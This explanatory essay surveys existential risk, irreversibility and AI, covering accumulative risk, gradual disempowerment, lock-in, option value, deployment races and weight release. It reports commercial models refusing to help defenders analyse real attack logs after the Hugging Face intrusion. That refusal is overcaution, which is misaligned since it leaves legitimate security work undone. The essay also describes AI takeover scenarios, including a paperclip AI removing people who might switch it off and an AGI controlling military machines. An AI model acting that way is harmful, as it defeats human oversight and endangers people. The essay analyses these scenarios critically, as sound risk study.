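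Human extinction might not leave the Earth without a civilisation permanently. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that some species would evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years remaining. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together these guesses imply roughly a one-in-four chance that it stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears. That is a large assumption, and a later civilisation would not reduce the harm to the people who died.

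### Decisive and accumulative AI risks

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden disaster. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock causes it to collapse.

The standard illustration of a decisive risk is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers and factories because they help it make more, and it removes people because they might switch it off. The takeover cannot be reversed because more computing power makes the AI more capable, and a more capable AI can acquire more computing power and is harder to stop. This cycle has no natural limit, unlike the growth of a predator population, which shrinks when its prey runs out.

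Critics of such stories object that each step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation could be useful to an AI with almost any goal, but deny that every capable system must therefore seek power or resist being stopped. Anyone who tells a story that ends in extinction must also explain why intervention fails and why no scattered group survives. Kasirzadeh finds the paperclip example elegant but too simple to describe how AI systems interact with a complicated world.

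Her own scenario for accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and attackers use household devices to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on how to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

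In this account, the collapse is irreversible because society has already lost the ability to correct mistakes. Societies normally recover from a blackout because engineers, banks, governments and neighbours all help, but in the scenario each of these is already failing. The scenario still belongs to the formula's catastrophe branch because it ends in a sudden breakdown. The slow damage beforehand makes that breakdown more likely and lowers the recovery probability.

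Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without permanent loss to humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to last, since the world recovered from the pandemic.

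### Gradual disempowerment

A permanent loss might also happen without a breakdown. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, as AI takes over the work that gives them that influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people even moderately well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers, who also become customers when they spend their wages. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who are willing to obey. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. If AI systems did most of the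 work and generated most of the tax revenue, every government could end up in a similar position.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Remedies in one area can also cause problems in another. For example, if a government supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, people would still have an income but would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but have no real say, from a harsher one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

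People have reversed many injustices by striking, refusing orders or rebelling. These methods work because rulers and employers need people. Automated workers do not strike, and automated security forces could detect unrest early and suppress it. Past regimes could be monstrous, but they tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an automated state would not face this risk of collapse.

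The main objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

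The history is less reassuring than this suggests, because Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the weavers' employers at least still needed workers of some kind. Kulveit and colleagues would expect resistance to get harder the longer people wait, and competition to wear down the differences between countries. The two positions are compatible if resistance works early and fails late. The loss would then become permanent at some point in between, possibly without anyone recognising it at the time. Resistance might also be dangerous, since Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

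### Lock-in through AI

Some people might deliberately use AI to make their preferred order permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what human minds can do. They treat a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome becomes far less uncertain. MacAskill builds on their work but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". He points out that the rulers of a locked-in society might be able to change it but never want to.

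In MacAskill's summary of the argument, a single power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and gives the AGI control of police and military machines. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI to check that they have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court has to interpret the American constitution.

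Each of these steps closes off a way in which past regimes have ended, such as dictators dying, successors having other ideas, or soldiers changing sides. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind and staff the government, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers could also design new generations, most of them probably AIs, to approve of the regime, and would then not need to spy on them. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political views. Outside shocks would become rarer once one power ruled the world, or once rivals could defend themselves but not conquer one another. A summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, extends the point to space, where the first owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely if defenders have a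 strong enough advantage.

MacAskill thinks present events could have permanent effects, despite the objection that nothing in human history has stayed fixed and so their effects will eventually fade. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always comes to rest. The main causes of past upheaval were death, new inventions, rebellion and foreign rivals, and he thinks advanced technology could remove all of them.

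The reply depends on AGI arriving within the lifetimes of people now alive and on very rapid technological progress afterwards. It also depends on rulers being able to give an AI exactly the goal they want and to verify that the AI has kept it. Later comparisons with the original AGI would not reveal a flaw that the original already had, so the result might be permanent without being what anyone wanted.

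*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias of his earlier book, makes a different criticism, arguing that he mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any departure from its values. In the other, nobody is in charge, and the values that compete best become the most common. Preventing a world government would block the takeover but would not stop the competition, which is close to the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

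MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future could be by about a third, and he attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Some of that reduction would be good, since a society can lock in good institutions as well as bad ones. But if he is roughly right, the earlier example's 0.1% for permanent losses without a catastrophe is probably much too low.

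## The value of keeping options open

If an act is irreversible and people may learn more about its effects before they have to decide, waiting has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher proved this for the development of wild land and called the extra value quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

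The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the standard illustration, a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because its plants may contain valuable genetic information. An analyst would normally compare the average of the forest's possible values with the value of the crops, and recommend clearing or keeping the forest on that basis. But clearing is irreversible, while a government that keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, after biologists have studied it. The prospect of learning therefore adds to the value of keeping the forest but not to the value of clearing it.

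The result holds only when uncertainty, irreversibility and learning are all present. Without uncertainty, the government would have nothing to learn by waiting. If the forest could grow back at once, the government could clear it, see what happened and correct the mistake. And if biologists will know no more next year than they do today, waiting won't help the government make a better decision.

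Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows where the usual calculation goes wrong. An analyst who averages the uncertain benefits and then picks the better option gets the value of the best single choice. Someone who learns the truth before choosing can pick the better option in each case, and the average of those choices is higher whenever the news might change the decision. In symbols, where E stands for expected value:

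*E[max(keep, clear)] ≥ max(E[keep], E[clear])*

Fisher admits that he, like "generations of benefit/cost analysts", used the cruder method. The inequality does not depend on risk aversion, so it applies even to someone who cares only about expected value. Fisher also proved that quasi-option value is mathematically the same as the option value that economists had found in business investment. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which is a right to buy later with no obligation to do so.

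### A worked example

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it still yields 10 in the first period but causes a permanent loss of 150 in the second. Anyone who waits one period gives up the first benefit but learns whether the technology is safe.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
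|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −140 | 4 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Deploying now is worth 10 + 9 − 15 = 4, so someone who compares it only with never deploying would go ahead. Waiting is worth 9, because it keeps the likely gain of the second period and avoids the loss. By the OECD's definition, quasi-option value is the gain over the best choice that ignores the possibility of waiting, which here is 9 − 4 = 5. (Fisher measures it from the value of holding off without learning, which is 0, and would get 9.)

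The figure of 5 is also the most harm from delay that would be worth accepting. Suppose that waiting does irreversible harm of 6, perhaps because people die whom the technology would have saved. Waiting is then worth 9 − 6 = 3, which is less than the 4 from deploying now, so it is better to deploy now. The result depends just as much on deployment being irreversible. If the owner could switch off a harmful technology at the start of the second period and avoid the loss, deploying now would be worth 10 + 9 = 19 and nobody should wait.

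Quasi-option value is the gain from making the decision properly, so the OECD warns against adding it to a cost-benefit sum as though it were another benefit of the forest. Anyone who has already compared all three rows of the table doesn't need to calculate it. Economists have rarely measured its size. The OECD describes one study, of forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

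### Whether waiting teaches anything

The example assumes that one period of waiting reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, but real tests miss things. Suppose instead that testing catches a harmful technology 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A 2% chance of deploying something harmful remains, and waiting is worth 9 − 3 = 6, compared with 4 for deploying immediately. If testing catches only 60%, waiting is worth 3, which is less than 4. The break-even detection rate is two-thirds, and a delay without any testing is worth nothing.

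This condition is hard to meet for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because the evidence has to come from something other than the disaster. That evidence may also come only from using the resource. Economists call this dependent learning, and Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, list it among the cases in which the 1974 result can fail. A government that leaves a forest alone may never find out how the soil responds to farming, and it could learn more from clearing one small plot than from ten years of waiting.

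Some arguments for releasing AI systems step by step rest on the same point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended gradual deployment as a way for society to get used to the technology. A small trial can be better than both a full launch and a pause because it brings some benefit and yields information, but only if the trial cannot cause the permanent loss. This is harder to guarantee for software, which people can copy, than for a plot of land.

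### When learning does not favour delay

Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise in a straight line with the size of the project. But many decisions are about how much to do, and their benefits level off or accelerate. In 1980 the economist L. G. Epstein asked how the prospect of better information should change the size of the first step in such cases. He found that the answer depends on how the value of making that step slightly larger varies with what people later come to believe. If the graph of that relationship bends downwards (is concave), better information calls for a smaller first step, and if it bends upwards, a larger one. This condition does not depend on irreversibility, so the prospect of learning can justify either more caution or less.

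In Epstein's clearest counterexample, the prospect of learning gives some people a reason to give up flexibility. Someone spreads their wealth over three periods and will learn, before the second, what return their later savings will earn. Saving more at the start keeps more options open. A person who does not mind uneven spending will save more and wait to learn the return. A person who strongly prefers steady spending will save less, because the information will help them use the remaining money better and they would rather enjoy some of that gain now.

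Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, accept this exception but think such cases are rare. They dispute another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm has to buy its machinery before it knows the price of its product. The prospect of learning the price sometimes leads the firm to buy more machines and sometimes fewer, which Epstein took as a failure of the 1974 result. Narain and colleagues reply that which choice is flexible depends on how easily workers can replace machines. If they can do so easily, a firm with few machines can hire when prices turn out high, but otherwise only a firm with many machines can expand. In both cases the firm moves towards flexibility. Under a simpler test in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility grows.

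The original argument therefore holds for a yes-or-no choice about a catastrophic technology. The savings exception still partly applies, because a society may be unable to make up later for what it goes without today. For example, a medicine that arrives ten years late can't help the people who needed it in the meantime.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

The forest example gives a clear answer because only clearing the forest is irreversible. In climate policy, both choices are hard to reverse. Continuing to emit greenhouse gases closes off choices, but a country that replaces its coal plants cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. People worried about the atmosphere and people worried about wasted investment can therefore both appeal to Arrow and Fisher, and they will reach opposite conclusions.

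Saphores and Carr modelled this conflict using a pollutant whose amount in the environment fluctuates unpredictably and a planner who chooses when to pay a sunk cost that permanently lowers emissions. When the fluctuations are small, neither irreversibility dominates and there is no simple rule. When they are large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately. The model assumes that damage grows faster than the amount of pollutant, so an unexpected rise adds more damage than an equal fall prevents. The result also depends on the kind of uncertainty. They report that Robert Pindyck studied uncertainty about how much society would mind the damage, rather than about the amount of pollutant, and found that more uncertainty was a reason to postpone the investment.

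Pointing out that a choice is irreversible does little to settle a decision until someone has compared the permanent losses on each side. In the worked example, deploying now carried a 10% chance of losing 150, while waiting carried a certain loss of 6, which was enough to reverse the decision. If the possible loss had been 1,500, deploying now would have been worth 10 + 9 − 150 = −131, and the loss of 6 from waiting would not have changed the decision.

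### The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

The legal form of the argument comes from Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should spend money or take other precautions to keep the option of preventing it later. They may never use that option if the danger turns out to be small. Sunstein treats catastrophic harm under a separate principle, which concerns worst cases.

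Parts of the idea were already in law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to discuss "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", and courts have insisted that they do this before they make the commitments.

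Sunstein sums up the attitude as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's advice, because both mean avoiding the step that nobody can take back, even if that step happens by default. The government with the forest keeps its options open by doing nothing, whereas a government worried about the climate has to act, because emissions continue unless somebody cuts them.

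Sunstein's principle does not include a way to calculate how much keeping an option open is worth. We can calculate that the delay in the example is worth 5 because the example supplies every payoff and probability, but the principle is meant for regulators who do not have those numbers. The numbers for climate change are better than for most dangers, but they still left room for disagreement. Sunstein cites a 2000 calculation by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that a ten-year delay in cutting emissions would cost very little.

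### Waiting while a rival does not

Quasi-option value assumes that the option will still be there after the wait. But if a company holds back an AI system, someone else may launch one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this as a race to deploy AGI between two identical players, meant to represent the United States and China.

Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the slower player receives a share *S*. With probability 1 − *π* it is unsafe, and both players lose *D*. The expected payoffs are:

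*deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*letting the rival deploy = SπV − (1 − π)D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. It cancels when a player compares them, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to go first. Suppose, for example, that the winner takes the whole prize of 20, deploying costs 9, and the system is safe with probability 90%.

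| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −6 | −15 | 9 |
| 300 | −21 | −30 | 9 |
| 1,500 | −141 | −150 | 9 |

Each player rushes to deploy even though it expects to do worse than the 0 both would get if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With a loss of 150, the region runs from 10 to about 27, and with a loss of 300, it extends to about 43. Fear of catastrophe can even speed the players up, because if each thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, going first also seems to reduce the risk. This motive gets stronger as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

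Much of this depends on the second column of payoffs, which assumes that if one side holds back, the rival is certain to deploy just as early and just as unsafely. Suppose instead that the rival has only an even chance of deploying. When the loss is 150, holding back then has an expected payoff of −7.5, slightly worse than the −6 from going first. When the loss is 300, the expected payoffs are −15 for holding back and −21 for going first. The size of the disaster now matters, because doubling it changes the decision. Tan makes a related point about nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason for restraint.

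According to Tan, a RAND analysis by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they describe the time before a race has begun, whereas in a race that is under way each side already expects the other to accelerate. Which model fits better is an empirical question that depends on how much one side's restraint affects what the other does.

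The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If the two players split the prize equally, neither has any reason to hurry. In the example with a loss of 150, guaranteeing the slower player about 38% of the prize would be enough to make both wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two together. Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the loss that each player would suffer. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the loss were global ruin, but smaller deposits would still help. Monitoring would let a leader who is safely ahead slow down, but it could also cause a rush once the slower player sees that the leader is about to finish.

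Tan assumes that delay produces knowledge. In the model, the chance that the system is safe is *π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent on safety research before deployment and *λ* is the speed of learning. Each additional year of research raises that chance, though by less than the year before. If *λ* were close to zero, a pause would be worth little even to a developer with no rivals. Tan compares the players' payoffs at a single moment. The comparison explains why competitors might disregard the value of the option to wait, but Tan leaves estimating that value to later work.

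### Releasing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is a clearer case of an irreversible act. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can still withdraw it or publish the weights later, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning seems to favour keeping the weights private for a while.

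Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that the benefit of withholding a model depends on whom the delay affects. State agencies and organised criminals may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or use a comparable foreign model, while a small hospital that needs to defend its network often can't. Commey assumes that both groups find substitutes at random times, with a baseline average of about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 for defenders. After a year of withholding, roughly 61% of those attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have an adequate substitute, so releasing the model would help defenders more if it were equally useful to both groups.

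The comparison reverses easily. If defenders find substitutes quickly and attackers slowly, release can add nearly four times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, so a release gives them almost its full power. Safeguards built into published weights can still deter them, although a skilled attacker can remove the safeguards.

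He compares four policies by their total benefit to society, including a one-time cost because nobody can take back published weights. He then repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and again with wider ranges for those assumptions.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best | Share with wider limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18% | 32% |
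| Selected defenders first, then everyone | −1.067 | 31% | 24% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 44% | 33% |
| Immediate release with few restrictions | −1.955 | 7% | 11% |

Each policy is best under some assumptions. The percentages change a good deal with the chosen limits, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Commey picked the values to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and did not estimate them from data.

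A head start helps defenders only if they install working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With the baseline figures and the best window, about 1.7 years, they have roughly a 72% chance of doing so. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, the chance can be as low as 11% for a one-year window, and extending the window barely helps. A one-year head start is therefore weak evidence that defenders were any safer at the end of it.

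In this model, waiting helps because it gives time to prepare. The laboratory commits to a policy at the start and never revises it, so it cannot learn that the AI model is more or less dangerous than it thought. If it could, the case for keeping weights private at first would be stronger. But, as in the climate problem, both choices risk irreversible losses. Private weights could be stolen, for example, or the company that controls them could be politically captured. As Commey gives these risks more weight, the share of combinations in which controlled access is best falls from about 26% to 13%.

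A laboratory that delays releasing a model also gains less time when others publish theirs. Commey cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that, by July 2026, the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2019 OpenAI could spend 264 days releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in stages up to the largest version. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it first offered the model online. But the recommended equipment was at least 64 specialised processors, so many of the people who could download the model could not run it.

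Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The response team asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. Commey does not treat this as proof that open release is safer, because nobody ran a controlled comparison. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute model, or how quickly defenders turn access to a model into effective protection.

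## How much weight the loss of humanity's future receives

How much anyone should give up to avoid a permanent loss depends on how bad the loss would be. For human extinction, most of the disagreement about this concerns people who do not exist yet. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that peace is the best of these and extinction the worst, but Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger or smaller than the difference between the 99% war and extinction.

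With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and killing everyone would add another 83 million deaths. If only deaths count, the first gap is 99 times as large as the second. Parfit expected most people to consider the first gap larger, but he thought the second was much larger. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so if the survivors rebuild, nearly all of human history is still to come. Extinction would prevent all of it, including any further achievements in science, art and moral understanding.

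Most people disagree with Parfit, as he expected. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British public a version of his question, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the difference between 80% dying and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. The share was 50% in a group reminded that survivors could have a long future, and 77% in a group told that this future would be free of war, crime and sadness. The figures in an American sample were lower but followed the same pattern. People apparently disagree with Parfit partly because they don't think about the far future unless someone brings it up. However, agreement was highest in the group told that the future would be a utopia, which nobody can guarantee in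 real life.

### Bostrom's numbers and maxipok

Bostrom quantified the argument in his 2013 paper. If a billion people can live on the Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, then 10^16 lives (10 million billion) are still to come. Lowering the chance of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. His estimate rises to 10^52 lives if humanity spreads through space and minds can run on computers.

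This leads him to a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, someone who wants to do good impartially should give little weight to anything else.

MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), object that maxipok makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and that futures without one are on average half as good as the best possible. Raising the chance to 81% increases the expected value from 40% of the best possible future to 40.5%. Keeping the chance at 80% but raising the average from 50% to 60% increases the expected value to 48%, a gain that maxipok ignores. MacAskill and Assadi think such improvements are possible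 because people may lock in values and institutions this century. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replied that they attack a stricter rule than Bostrom may have meant and do not show that pursuing their alternatives would do more good.

Parfit's judgement and Bostrom's arithmetic both depend on the assumption that future lives count morally, and count about as much however distant they are. They also depend on those lives being worth living, on the survivors of a lesser catastrophe usually recovering, and on humanity having a long future if it survives the present danger. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with a belief that many of the argument's supporters hold, though it can seem the safest because the Earth will last.

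### If the danger never goes away

Many people who want more work on existential risk also think the risk is very high. Ord, for example, puts it at one in six for this century. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this pessimism weakens their case. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and in every century there is the same probability *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

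*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

If somebody can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but cannot change the risk in later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is this century's own value plus the expected value of everything after it. The expected gain is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. The next table shows the results when *f* is one half.

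| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4*v* | 499*v* |
| Value of surviving this century | 5*v* | 500*v* |
| Rise in the chance of surviving it | 10 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Value of halving the risk | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* |

In the dangerous world, halving the risk is far more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is short because a later disaster soon ends it. Even removing this century's risk entirely adds only *v*. When cuts are equal in percentage points, a higher risk weakens the case for reducing it, because a cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%.

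The model gives far smaller figures than Bostrom's. At today's birth rate, about 13 billion people are born in a century. With a constant risk of 20%, lowering this century's risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is therefore worth about 660 lives, compared with Bostrom's 100 million.

Future centuries might be better or more populous than this one, so Thorstad also lets their value grow. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

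| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| In proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| With the square of time | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |
| With the cube of time | 60.5*v* | 75 million *v* |

If each century is more valuable than the last, the stakes can become astronomical, but mainly for someone who thinks the risk is low. Exponential growth can make them astronomical even when the risk is high. With a 20% risk per century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite if each century is at least 25% more valuable than the last, which takes growth of only 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that such growth can't continue forever. If income per person kept rising by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

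He also considers an action that lowers the risk in every century, perhaps by founding an institution that never fails. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of *v*, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. The latter is large, but far below the values in Bostrom's argument.

### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. If humanity gets through, the risk falls and the future may be very long.

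Thorstad adds this to the model by assuming that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level for good. If *S* is the value of a future that starts at the lower level, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

*fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)S*

The first term covers what people gain during the perilous centuries and never exceeds *v*. The second covers the improved chance of reaching safety and can be huge. Here are some of Thorstad's results for a cut of a tenth and a 20% risk during the perilous period.

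| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The period of danger has to be short, and almost no risk can remain afterwards. In Thorstad's comparison, someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but someone who faces that chance every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

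A short time of perils also restores the intuition that a greater danger deserves more effort. If the period lasts only for this century, halving a 20% risk is worth about a hundred times as much as halving a 0.2% risk. The dispute is therefore about whether there are good reasons to expect the risk to fall steeply and soon.

Thorstad examines reasons to expect a large fall in risk and finds them inconclusive. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how that would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Even if all countries acted as one, a state with 5% of the world's people would have only twenty times as many people to protect as before. Settlements on other planets, which others expect to save humanity, would help against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 this century, and a hostile AI or an engineered disease could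 probably travel to Mars.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society spends a growing share of its income on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists blame new technology. It also assumes that societies allocate money well, but countries have an incentive to leave global safety to one another.

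In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. This is a large omission, because the AI-enforced lock-in that MacAskill describes could keep risk low for millions of years. But the low risk would be no benefit if the lock-in also kept a tyranny in power for that long, which it could.

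In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) replies that inconclusive arguments for the time of perils are enough, because in an expected value calculation a 1% chance that it is real can outweigh a 99% chance that it is not. If two perilous centuries led to a risk of one in ten million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 160,000*v*, and a 1% credence in that scenario would contribute about 1,600*v* to the expected value.

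Thorstad replies in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that nobody has justified giving the story a 1% probability. The story combines several strong claims: that risk is now 10–20% a century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. As a comparison, he imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs. He might give that a probability below 10^−100, and he thinks most detailed claims about the far future deserve tiny probabilities unless someone argues for them. Chappell responded in the comments that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default.

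The carols are a poor comparison in one respect, because people generally want to survive and so have a lasting reason to reduce the risk, whereas nobody has a reason to bring about the carols. The risk also need not fall suddenly. A commenter who had first objected to Chappell's essay worked out that the expected future can be enormous even if the risk per century only falls in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after, and so on. Humanity then has about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years, and halving this century's risk is worth more than 50,000*v*. Such a decline is somewhat plausible, because surviving for a long time is evidence that the risk per century is low. However, new technology could break the pattern, and Thorstad's request for evidence applies here too.

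Whether anyone should act on a very small chance of an enormous gain is a further question, which belongs to decision theory.

### Counting only people who exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed by never existing. In its simplest form, the view gives weight only to people alive today. Extinction is then terrible because it kills all 8.3 billion of them, and Parfit's second gap, between killing 99% of people and killing everyone, is only about as large as the difference in deaths. Members of the public do not clearly favor either view. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

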